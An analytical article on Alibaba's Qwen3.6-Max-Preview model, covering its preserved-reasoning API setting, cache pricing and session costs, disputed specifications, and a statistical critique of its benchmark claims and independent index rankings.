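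On 5 May Alibaba Cloud published a Japanese version of the launch post that still described the API as coming soon. The model had been in the catalogue for at least 11 days by then, so Alibaba evidently translated the old text without updating it.

### How preserve_thinking worked

Alibaba's standard chat interface does not store conversations, so a program has to send the history again with every request, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-turn conversations*. If someone asks for a science-fiction film and then asks who directed it, the second request must contain the first question, the model's answer and the new question. Otherwise, nothing in the request identifies the film.

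A reasoning model's reply has two parts, the reasoning and the visible answer, which arrive in separate fields. By default, Max-Preview worked only from the visible part of the history. Even if a program sent the old reasoning back, the model did not take it into account. The preserve_thinking setting changed this as follows:

1. The program sends the first question and saves both the reasoning and the answer that come back.
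2. The next request contains the first question, the answer with its reasoning attached, and the new question. It also sets preserve_thinking to true.
3. Alibaba's service adds the old reasoning to the model's input, so the model can draw on it when it works out the next reply.
4. Alibaba counts the old reasoning as input and charges for it, both in this request and in every later one that includes it.

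The setting was off by default, and it did nothing if the program had discarded the reasoning. Alibaba's service returned no error in that case, so a developer could easily believe the feature was working when it wasn't. Xiaomi's API for its MiMo models instead rejects a request if the program has left out the reasoning that went with earlier tool calls, according to Xiaomi MiMo's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*.

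Alibaba's guide illustrates the setting with Qwen3.6-Plus. A user asks which message queue, a system for passing messages between programs, would suit an online shop that handles ten million messages a day. The model compares three products in its reasoning and recommends RocketMQ. The user then asks why it ruled out Kafka, another of the three. With its earlier reasoning available, the model replies that it did not rule Kafka out, but that Kafka lacks some features, which the shop would have to build itself.

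The example shows the setting's mechanism more clearly than its benefit. The first visible answer called Kafka a workable choice, so the model could have corrected the user without its old reasoning. But the detailed comparison appeared only in the reasoning. Without that reasoning, the model would have had to come up with a new explanation, which might not have matched the original.

Alibaba recommended the setting for agents, which have more to gain from it. An agent's visible history records which commands it ran and what came back, but often not why it chose them. If a model rejects one way of repairing a program because it would break something else, and that thought appears only in reasoning that isn't preserved, the model may try the same repair twenty turns later. But preserving reasoning also keeps old mistakes in the context window and fills it faster.

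Other Chinese companies gave similar advice. Xiaomi warned that missing reasoning leaves the model with an incomplete context, and Tencent Cloud's *Preserved Thinking* recommends the technique for long jobs with many tool calls. Alibaba's launch post gives no scores with and without the setting, so we can't tell from these sources how much it helped Max-Preview. By August, Qwen3.8-Max retained its reasoning text by default, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

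### The context cache

Customers who resend the history with every request pay for the same text each time. A context cache reduces that cost by storing the service's work on the beginning of an input, called the prefix, and reusing it when a later request starts with the same prefix.

A request can reuse cached text only if the two match from the first token. In Alibaba's example, once the service has cached "ABCD", a request containing "ABE" can reuse "AB", but one containing "BCD" can't reuse anything. Developers therefore save the most by putting fixed instructions first and changing material last. An agent's history suits caching because each request normally repeats the previous one and adds to the end.

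Alibaba offered two main ways of using the cache:

| | Implicit cache | Explicit cache |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Automatically | The developer marks the text to store |
| Price when first stored | 100% of the input price | 125% |
| Price when reused | 20% | 10% |
| Minimum length | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Expiry | No fixed time | 5 minutes, restarting at each reuse |
| Reuse guaranteed | No | Yes, until it expires |

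A third mode, the session cache, applied the explicit cache's rates automatically in one of the OpenAI-compatible interfaces. Storing text cost more in the explicit cache than in the implicit one, but the explicit cache would be cheaper overall for any text that a program reused at least three times, even if the implicit cache never missed.

Cache expiry can make agents more expensive to run. If an agent starts a software test that takes six minutes, the explicit cache will expire before the result comes back, and the developer will pay the 125 per cent rate again on the whole history.

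These rules come from a page Alibaba last updated on 24 March, four weeks before Max-Preview appeared, so they don't by themselves establish this model's rates. Resellers' listings provide most of the missing evidence. WaveSpeedAI lists *qwen/qwen3.6-max-preview* at $1.63 per million tokens for storing text and $0.13 for reusing it, which are 125 and 10 per cent of the $1.30 input price. LLM Gateway, another reseller, also lists $0.13 for cached input. There is less evidence for the implicit rate. MuleRouter states on its page for the model that the implicit cache saved 80 per cent, which agrees with Alibaba's general rule.

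The implicit cache may not have worked from the first day. Qwen announced it as a new addition for the successor, Qwen3.7-Max, in a post that TraeAI republished, so new Max models evidently did not always have it at launch.

### What a long session cost

Resellers listed Alibaba's price for Max-Preview as $1.30 per million input tokens and $7.80 per million output tokens. APIYI gave the official rate as $1.28 and $7.68. The difference may come from converting a price in yuan. Several resellers offered discounts of 15 to 20 per cent.

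Requests with more than 128K input tokens, half the context window, cost more. WaveSpeedAI lists $2.00 for input and $12.00 for output above that point, both 54 per cent higher. Since the output price also depends on input length, the higher rate seems to have applied to the whole request, not only to the tokens beyond 128K.

To see the effect of preserved reasoning and caching, suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt and runs for 20 turns. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 3,000 visible tokens, which consist of the model's commands and answers and the results that come back.

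Without preserved reasoning, the first request contains 10,000 input tokens, the second 13,000, and the twentieth 67,000. Over all 20 requests that comes to:

20 × 10,000 + 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 770,000 tokens

With preserved reasoning, each request is 5,000 tokens longer than the one before, and the total rises to 1,150,000. The longest request has 105,000 tokens, so the lower price applies throughout. The input then costs:

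| | Without preserved reasoning | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Implicit cache, every repeated prefix reused | $0.27 | $0.41 |
| Explicit cache, never expiring | $0.20 | $0.31 |

The $0.41 figure assumes that the developer pays full price for 105,000 new tokens and a fifth of that price for 1,045,000 repeated ones. This is the best case for the implicit cache, since Alibaba did not guarantee that it would recognise a repeated prefix. With the explicit cache, a single pause of more than five minutes before the last turn would add about 15 cents, raising the total input cost by half.

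Output is charged in addition to input. The 40,000 reasoning tokens cost $0.31. If the model also wrote all of the visible text, it would produce 100,000 output tokens, which cost $0.78. The actual output cost is between these two figures, because command results count only as input. Using the higher figure, the whole session costs $1.78 without preserved reasoning or a cache, $2.28 with preserved reasoning alone, and $1.19 with preserved reasoning and a perfect implicit cache. The cache therefore saves $1.09, more than twice the $0.50 that preserving reasoning adds.

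Preserved reasoning could in principle offset its cost if the model no longer had to work out the same things again. To break even in this example, it would have to cut new reasoning from 2,000 tokens per turn to about 770 without a cache, or to about 1,390 with a perfect implicit cache. The larger cut seems a lot to expect, but the smaller one is more plausible. A developer might also accept a higher bill if the agent finished more jobs.

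The gap widens in longer sessions. With preserved reasoning, this agent would pass 128,000 input tokens, where the higher rate starts, on turn 25 instead of turn 41. If the input limit was 245,760 tokens, the agent would reach it on turn 49 with preserved reasoning and on turn 80 without it. The developer would then have to shorten or summarise the history, which changes the prefix and makes much of the cache useless.

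Alibaba priced the next model, Qwen3.7-Max, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Input cost nearly twice as much as in Max-Preview's lower price band, and output cost slightly less.

### What Alibaba did not disclose

Alibaba's launch post does not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data, data cutoff date or training methods. This was not unusual for the Max line. DeepLearning.AI lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of Qwen3.7-Max as undisclosed. Alibaba later published the size of Qwen3.8-Max but not its training data.

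Three false or unsupported figures circulated in place of the missing facts.

Van Weelie used the parameter counts of the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 35 billion in total and 3 billion active, to conclude that Alibaba had put Max-Preview's running costs ahead of its size. Claw Times, a news site, correctly assigned these numbers to the open model in one article, but in another it gave Max-Preview 3 billion active parameters and argued that the model was therefore much cheaper to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The 3 billion figure is hard to believe because APIYI charged about seven and a half times as much for Max-Preview as for Flash, which it identifies as the 35B-A3B model.

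The claim that this model has a context window of one million tokens is also wrong. Automatio, a company that sells automation software, described a "massive 1-million-token context window" and recommended giving the model entire code repositories at once. The real limit is about a quarter of that size, so a large repository could exceed it. The mistake probably came from Plus or Flash, which did have the longer window. Automatio's data table also lists image and video input and an output limit of 8K tokens for Max-Preview, both of which contradict Alibaba's specification.

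OpenRouter's figure of "approximately 1 trillion" parameters could be correct, but no known Alibaba source gives it for this model. WaveSpeedAI repeats the figure in a description that matches OpenRouter's almost word for word, so the two pages should not count as independent evidence. The number may have come from Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba described as having more than a trillion parameters. Max-Preview belonged to the same line of models, but Alibaba never said it was the same size.

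## Alibaba's own benchmark results

In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud claimed the top score for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on "six major coding benchmarks": SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SkillsBench, SciCode, QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench. The claim was true only among the few models Alibaba chose to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published higher scores on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 for newer models, and Moonshot AI did the same on launch day. Some of the leads are also so small that a slightly different set of tasks could have reversed them.

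### The six benchmarks

SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. In each task, the model gets a copy of a real software project and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It works as an agent, reading and editing files until it stops. The project is then run against tests the model has not seen. The task counts as solved if the tests that failed before the change now pass and those that passed before still pass. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Scale published 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects and kept more than a thousand others private, partly so that developers couldn't train on them.

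Terminal-Bench 2.0, built by a group led by researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a non-profit, has 89 tasks. In each task, the model gets a command line on an isolated computer and a job such as cracking the password of an archive, setting up a server for code or training a small text classifier. Automatic tests then check the final state of the computer and give no partial credit.

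SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark from the start-up BenchFlow and academic researchers, measures how much "skills" help an agent. Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that the agent can consult, for example on how to process a certain kind of file. The first version had 86 tasks from 11 fields, each with an automatic check. Well-written skills raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with running the tasks without them. Alibaba reports a single score, and its notes for the sister model Qwen3.6-27B don't make clear whether the agent had the skills. According to those notes, Alibaba ran 78 tasks and left out those that depend on outside online services.

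SciCode is a 2024 benchmark of 80 programming problems that scientists from several universities drew from their own research. They split the problems into 338 steps. For each step, the model writes a function, such as one part of a physics simulation, and tests compare the function's output with known results. Testers can count either the steps solved or the problems solved completely, and counting complete problems gives much lower scores. Alibaba lists SciCode under agentic coding, although in the original version the model writes code without running it.

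Alibaba made QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench itself. QwenClawBench tests models as personal assistants of the kind that OpenClaw, an open-source program, made popular. On its leaderboard, Qwen describes 100 tasks in eight domains. A program grades some of them, Claude grades others against a written list of criteria, and the rest get a combined grade:

final score = (program's weight × program's score) + (Claude's weight × Claude's score)

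If the program's score is below 75 per cent, Claude's score counts as zero. With weights of 0.6 for the program and 0.4 for Claude, an answer that gets 90 per cent from the program and 85 per cent from Claude scores 88. An answer that gets 70 per cent from the program and 95 per cent from Claude scores 42. The rule stops a model from earning points for good writing when its answer fails the basic requirements, but it also makes the total jump at the threshold. If Claude gives 95 per cent, raising the program's score from 74 to 75 per cent lifts the total from about 44 to 83.

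Outsiders can run QwenClawBench; LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, links to the dataset on GitHub. In its notes for the open model of 16 April, which Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* reproduces, Qwen called the benchmark internal and promised to release it soon. Qwen no longer called it internal in its notes for the 27B model of 22 April, so the benchmark probably came out at about the same time as Max-Preview.

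QwenWebBench remained internal to Alibaba. It tests how well models write code for browser content from prompts in English or Chinese, across seven categories that include games, animations and data visualisations. Software displays the result, and an AI model that can process images judges both the code and its appearance. Alibaba converts these judgements into Elo-style ratings, as in chess, where only the difference between two ratings matters. Alibaba does not give the number of tasks in its notes.

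| Benchmark | Built by | Tasks | Score | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | 731 public | % solved | Yes, but not Alibaba's altered version |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Stanford, Laude Institute and others | 89 | % solved | Yes |
| SkillsBench | BenchFlow and academics | 86, of which Alibaba used 78 | % solved | Yes |
| SciCode | University scientists | 80 problems, 338 steps | % solved | Yes |
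| QwenClawBench | Alibaba | 100 | Average grade | Yes |
| QwenWebBench | Alibaba | Undisclosed | Elo-style rating | No |

### Scores and stated gains

Alibaba published its full results as an image, and the text of the post lists only selected gains over Qwen3.6-Plus. The table below combines those gains with the Max-Preview scores that early readers and reviewers took from the announcement. The last column comes from Alibaba Cloud's model card for Qwen3.6-27B, which was published two days later and also includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for comparison. A dash marks a figure missing from all of these sources.

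| Benchmark | Max-Preview | Gain over Plus | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.3 | – | 57.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4 | +3.8 | 59.3 |
| SkillsBench | about 55.6 | +9.9 | 45.3 |
| SciCode | – | +6.3 | – |
| QwenClawBench | – | – | 52.3 |
| QwenWebBench | 1558 | – | 1536 |
| NL2Repo | – | +5.0 | 43.2 |
| SuperGPQA | – | +2.3 | 70.6 |
| QwenChineseBench | – | +5.3 | – |
| ToolcallFormatIFBench | – | +2.8 | – |

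The SkillsBench score of 55.6 is an estimate. Build Fast with AI, a training company that reviewed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on 21 April, put the model's lead over Claude at 10.3 points, and the estimate assumes the comparison was with Opus 4.5.

The last four benchmarks in the table are not among the six. NL2Repo asks an agent to build a complete software library from a written description. Alibaba reports a 5-point gain on it but does not claim first place, so another model in the comparison presumably scored higher. SuperGPQA asks graduate-level questions in 285 subjects. QwenChineseBench, as its name suggests, tests Chinese, and Alibaba counts it as a test of knowledge. ToolcallFormatIFBench measures whether a model keeps to the required format when it calls a tool, which matters for agents because a malformed call can stop a job.

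Early reports disagree with the post on the size of the SciCode gain. Build Fast with AI and Claw Times, which cited BigGo Finance, put it at 10.8 points instead of 6.3. Machine Herald's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Topping Six Coding Benchmarks* (2026) repeated the higher number on 23 April. By 27 April, Alibaba Cloud's post listed the gain as 6.3 points.

Alibaba doesn't seem to have announced a correction. It may well have revised the figure quietly, because the early reports match the post on every other gain they mention. A single copying error could also have spread from one site to the next. But Build Fast with AI cites Alibaba's post and lists the NL2Repo gain, which is missing from the BigGo figures in Claw Times, so it probably didn't get its numbers from those figures. Qwen's website and Alibaba Cloud's blog could also have carried different versions. Whatever happened,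 6.3 is the figure to use. The difference matters because Build Fast with AI called the 10.8-point gain the most important number in the release.

The press also reported a much larger lead on QwenWebBench than Alibaba's own figures support. Rowe (2026), in *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview Challenges GPT-5.4 on Agentic Coding*, and Build Fast with AI both give Claude Opus 4.5 a rating of 1182, which would put Max-Preview 376 points ahead. In an Elo system, the expected share of wins for a model that leads by *d* points is:

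1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 376-point lead means winning about 90 per cent of comparisons. But Qwen's card for the 27B model lists Opus 4.5 at 1536. If the two ratings are on the same scale, Max-Preview's lead was only 22 points, which means a win rate of about 53 per cent. Adding new models to such a system can shift all the ratings, but it should not erase a gap of more than 350 points between two existing models. The same card lists Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 1186, so someone may have read the wrong column of the image. Rowe called QwenWebBench the model's "clearest genuine lead", but it was probably one of its narrowest.

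### The models Alibaba compared

Alibaba's comparison included its own Qwen3.6-Plus, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. It left out Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and every OpenAI model, as Hacker News readers noticed within hours.

The table below adds the scores that developers published for those models. The scores for other companies' models come from their own developers, except for Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro.

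| Model | Released | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Compared by Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 57.1 (Alibaba's test) | 59.3 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 53.4 | 65.4 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 57.7 | 75.1 | No |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 58.4 | 63.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 64.3 | 69.4 | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 58.6 | 66.7 | No |
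| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April 2026 | 57.3 | 65.4 | – |

On these numbers, Max-Preview would be fifth of seven on SWE-bench Pro and would share fourth place with Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Alibaba had a good excuse for leaving out Opus 4.7, which had come out only four days earlier, since repeated long agentic tests and a launch post take time to prepare. That doesn't explain the absence of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about ten and six weeks old. The simplest explanation is that Alibaba reused an old baseline. The card for Qwen3.6-27B also has Opus 4.5 as its only Claude model, which makes more sense because few people expected a small open model to compete with Anthropic's latest. But customers considering a flagship want to know how it compares with the best alternative on sale.

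Alibaba claimed first place for Max-Preview on SWE-bench Pro with a score of 57.3, in a comparison that included GLM-5.1, although Z.ai had reported 58.4 for GLM-5.1. Both claims can be true because Alibaba altered the benchmark and retested the other models on its own version. GLM-5.1 must then have scored lower in Alibaba's test than in Z.ai's.

Build Fast with AI mistakenly reported that Max-Preview beat GLM-5.1 on SWE-bench Pro by 58.4 to 56.6. The 58.4 is GLM-5.1's own published score, and the 56.6 appears to be Qwen3.6-Plus's. If so, Max-Preview improved on Plus by only 0.7 points, which would explain why Alibaba didn't mention this benchmark among its gains.

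### Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on the same day, so Alibaba could not have included it in its results. Only two benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, appeared in both companies' announcements, and Kimi scored 1.3 points higher on each. A Hacker News reader compared the results and pointed out that Kimi was also cheaper, at $4 per million output tokens against $7.80 for Qwen.

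Going by the companies' own figures, Alibaba's claim to first place on these benchmarks was therefore out of date on the day it was made. Some coverage missed this. Rowe quotes Kimi's 58.6 on SWE-bench Pro and then reports that Alibaba "claims Max-Preview leads here as well", but doesn't give Max-Preview's score, which would have shown the conflict.

A lead of 1.3 points amounts to only nine or ten of the 731 tasks on SWE-bench Pro and about one of the 89 on Terminal-Bench. If Alibaba's 0.2-point lead over Opus 4.5 is too small to matter, Kimi's lead over Alibaba doesn't mean much either.

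### Sampling error

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar tasks that its authors might have chosen. With a different sample, the same model would get a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Max-Preview scored 57.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. It scored 65.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, with a standard error of 5.0 points. A range of two standard errors on either side covers the true value about 95 per cent of the time, so the scores are roughly 57 ± 4 and 65 ± 10.

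When two models' scores each have such an error, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which is larger than either error alone. As a rule of thumb, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Max-Preview compared with | Benchmark | Difference | Standard error | More than twice the error? |
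|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | +0.2 | 2.6 | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | SWE-bench Pro | −1.3 | 2.6 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Pro | −7.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +6.1 | 7.2 | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | −1.3 | 7.1 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | −9.7 | 6.8 | No |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +3.8 | 7.2 | No |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | SkillsBench | +9.9 | 8.0 | No |
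| Qwen3.6-Plus | SciCode | +6.3 | 3.8 | No |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 0.4 | Yes |

Alibaba's smallest listed gain, on SuperGPQA, is statistically the most secure because that benchmark has more than 26,000 questions. SciCode's error is probably larger than the table suggests, because the calculation treats all 338 steps as independent, but a model that misunderstands a problem is likely to fail several of that problem's steps.

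For most of the other rows, this method is too strict. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers every model's score and affects the difference much less. The error of the difference then depends mainly on how often exactly one of the two models solves a task. Alibaba did not publish results for individual tasks, but if this happened on 20 per cent of them, the error would fall to about 1.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, 4.7 on Terminal-Bench and 4.9 on SkillsBench. The SkillsBench gain would just reach twice its error. The lead over Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench still would not, and the lead of 0.2 points on SWE-bench Pro would still be far smaller than its error.

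Alibaba also averaged five runs on Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, at least for the sister models. This removes some of the luck in a single run, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, but it doesn't add any tasks. If every Terminal-Bench task were equally difficult, five runs would reduce the standard error of Max-Preview's score from 5.0 to 2.3 points. In practice, models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so the true figure is between the two.

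QwenClawBench has 100 tasks, which implies a standard error of up to 5 points. Five of the six models on the 27B model card scored between 51.8 and 53.4, and the small Qwen3.6-27B unexpectedly came first, ahead of Opus 4.5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because the benchmark barely separates models of such different sizes, it gives little support to a claim of first place unless the winner is far ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the tier below Opus, leads Qwen's later leaderboard of 12 models with 60.5, but that leaderboard uses version 1.1 of the benchmark, so its scores may not be comparable with those from April.

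The gains over Plus are more convincing together than individually. Alibaba lists seven, on tests of quite different abilities, and it would be surprising for Max-Preview to lead on all of them if the two models were equally good. But Alibaba chose which gains to mention, and it introduced the coding results with "e.g.", so there were others. Max-Preview was very probably better than Plus overall, though it is harder to say from these numbers by how much.

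### Agent software and settings

Calculations of sampling error assume that all the models were tested under the same conditions, and often they were not. An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, which controls what tools the model has, how it receives the results and when it must stop.

For Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B, Alibaba ran SWE-bench Pro with an internal scaffold that let the model run commands and edit files. Alibaba Cloud says in its Plus post that it corrected "some problematic tasks" and tested all the models on the corrected set. The notes for the 27B model repeat this almost word for word. Alibaba released Max-Preview between these two models, so it almost certainly used the same procedure for Max-Preview.

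Correcting a task is reasonable if its test rejects valid solutions. But the notes don't identify the corrected tasks, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the corrections helped some models more than others. Engineers could have favored Qwen unintentionally, for example by looking for faults mainly in the tasks it had failed.

These choices can change a score by much more than the gap between leading models. Scale's public leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.5 about 46 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, while Alibaba measured 57.1 for the same model, 11 points higher. Anthropic reports 53.4 for the newer Opus 4.6, nearly 4 points below Alibaba's figure for Opus 4.5, but the newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. Rowe puts that 53.4 in a table next to Alibaba's claim of first place, which makes Max-Preview look clearly better than Opus 4.6, though most of that gap could come from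 the test procedure.

The same caution applies to results that look bad for Alibaba. Opus 4.7's 64.3 and Kimi's 58.6 come from other scaffolds and probably from the uncorrected tasks. But Alibaba's procedure seems to produce relatively high scores, so Opus 4.7 might have been even further ahead if Alibaba had tested it. Kimi's lead is too small to guess whether it would have grown or shrunk.

Terminal-Bench scores should be easier to compare, because Alibaba used Harbor and Terminus-2, the standard software from the benchmark's developers. But Alibaba gave Plus and the 27B model three hours per task on a machine with 32 processor cores and 48 gigabytes of memory, while the benchmark normally sets separate limits for each task, many of them much tighter. More time lets a slow reasoning model finish, and more memory prevents crashes unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic reported in early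 2026 that hardware limits alone could move Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by about 6 points.

Alibaba Cloud's card gives Opus 4.5 a score of 59.3, the same score Anthropic published when it launched the model. The card's 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-bench Pro, also matches Anthropic's figure. Alibaba probably copied both scores instead of running the tests again. If so, Max-Preview was tested under Alibaba's generous limits and Opus 4.5 under Anthropic's, and that difference could account for much of Max-Preview's 6.1-point lead.

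## Independent tests and the question of verbosity

Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.6-Max-Preview within a week of its launch and gave it 51.8 points on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored 50 on the same version, so the result supports Alibaba's claim of an improvement, but the gain was small. Artificial Analysis also measured how much text the model generated, which helps assess the complaint that it was too verbose.

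### Ten tests in one score

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index was in use from January to June 2026. According to the methodology page, it had four categories of tests, each making up a quarter of the score.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents for tasks from 44 occupations |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated customer repair a phone service |
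| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete 44 difficult jobs on a command line |
| Coding | SciCode | Write functions for scientific research problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline to |
| General | AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents |
| General | IFBench | Follow exact instructions about the form of an answer |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many fields |
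| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve research problems in physics |

Artificial Analysis introduced this version because the best models had come close to the maximum on several older tests. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 or below. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 led the new ranking in January with 50 points, so a score of 51.8 would have been the highest three months before Max-Preview came out.

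The tests within a category did not all count equally. Artificial Analysis also published a separate Coding Index, on which Max-Preview scored 44.9. The model had 43.9 on Terminal-Bench Hard and 46.9 on SciCode, and these produce 44.9 only if Terminal-Bench counts double:

(2 × 43.9 + 46.9) / 3 = 44.9

The same formula gives the published 42.9 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

The score of 51.8 is an average across very easy and very hard tests, not the percentage of questions the model got right. One of the tests, GDPval-AA, has no answer key, so a Gemini model from Google compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis turns these choices into an Elo rating and converts it to the scale of the index.

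Artificial Analysis gave every model the same prompts and agent software, and let each reasoning model write as much as its developer allowed.

### Max-Preview and its rivals

A Chinese copy of the ranking, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), records the version 4.0 scores as of 31 May. It includes most of Max-Preview's competitors but not Max-Preview itself. The table adds Max-Preview's score and the January score that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 4.5.

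| Model | Index, version 4.0 | In Alibaba's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | No |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 51.8 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46 | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 | No |

Max-Preview scored higher than all three models in Alibaba's launch comparison and lower than the three strongest models Alibaba left out. Its lead over GLM-5.1 was about a point. Its lead over Opus 4.5 is less certain than it looks in the table, because after January Artificial Analysis changed the AI model grading some tests and adjusted the GDPval-AA ratings without giving the index a new version number.

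Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the previous Max model, scored 40 in January. Max-Preview scored almost 12 points higher less than three months later, but most of that gain had already come with Plus on 2 April. The next model, Qwen3.7-Max, reached 56.6 in May.

The small open Qwen3.6-27B trailed Max-Preview by about six points and beat the 397-billion-parameter model from the previous generation by one. Alibaba had also found the 27B model stronger than the 397B model, but had reported this only for coding.

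These scores cannot be compared with those from later versions of the index. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June, replaced or upgraded three tests, dropped IFBench and gave agentic work more weight. Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 52 to 44, which reversed their order even though neither model had changed. Max-Preview had been level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its position on the new tests could have been quite different.

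A later page in Spanish, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3.6 Max Preview*, gives the model an estimated 28 points, compared with a median of 12 for comparable models. The drop from 51.8 reflects harder tests, not a decline in the model. By version 5.0.1, in November, Artificial Analysis listed no score for it.

### Why its rank differs between reports

Decrypt, a news site, placed Max-Preview second on the index, behind Meta's Muse Spark. Other accounts placed it third or much lower. They all used roughly the same score but ranked the model against different sets of competitors.

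Second place cannot refer to the whole index, since Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all scored higher. It probably refers to a price class. Artificial Analysis compares a closed model with others of similar price, using a blend of three parts input to one part output. At its later list prices, Max-Preview cost:

(3 × $1.30 + $7.80) / 4 = $2.93 per million tokens

That price belongs in the most expensive class, above $1, together with Opus 4.7. But Alibaba's API was just opening when the first reports appeared, and Artificial Analysis may not yet have had a price. Something similar seems to have happened with Plus. Dataconomy, which copied the Artificial Analysis data on 8 April, lists Plus at $0 and compares it with a class whose median score was 13. Plus later cost $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output, or $1.13 on the same blend, which also puts it in the most expensive class.

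Meta had not opened Muse Spark's API to the general public in April, so that model probably had no list price either. Decrypt's ranking makes sense if both models were in a class for free or unpriced models, and only Muse Spark scored higher than Max-Preview there. One new entry above Max-Preview would then have moved it to third place. This is an inference, but it explains why the reports mention Muse Spark and none of the better-known models that scored higher.

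In April 2026, the technology blog nnewstech reported that Qwen3.6-Max-Preview tied for fourth place with Muse Spark and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and placed sixth in coding. The blog most likely used a chart of selected models. Fourth place is consistent with a chart that puts one leading model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the tie and omits Kimi K2.6, which came out on the same day as Max-Preview. The ranking can't have been limited to one model per company, since Sonnet 4.6 is also from Anthropic.

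The 31 May list is more complete and has a separate entry for each reasoning setting. Four entries tied for 14th with a score of 52, and Max-Preview would have tied with them. Three of the 13 entries above them are additional settings of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Max-Preview would have tied for 11th if each model were counted once.

| Rank | Where it comes from | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
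| 2nd | Decrypt | Models in the same price class at launch |
| 4th, tied | nnewstech | Selected leading models in April |
| 11th, tied | Calculated from the 31 May list | Each model once |
| 14th to 18th, tied | Calculated from the 31 May list | Each reasoning setting separately |

Reports about the next Qwen model disagree for the same reason. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* places Qwen3.7-Max fifth or seventh, depending on whether a model's reasoning levels are counted separately. It is seventh on the 31 May list, where GPT-5.5 takes up three of the six places above it, and fifth if GPT-5.5 is counted once.

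Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026) ranks Max-Preview 19th of 525 models by the site's own score, not by the Intelligence Index. The site mentions a deduction of four for "regional accessibility".

For someone choosing a model, the gaps between scores are more useful than these ranks. Several models scored within a point of Max-Preview, so a trivial change in its score could have moved it four or five places. The gap of about five points between it and Opus 4.7 is more meaningful.

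### Gains over Qwen3.6-Plus

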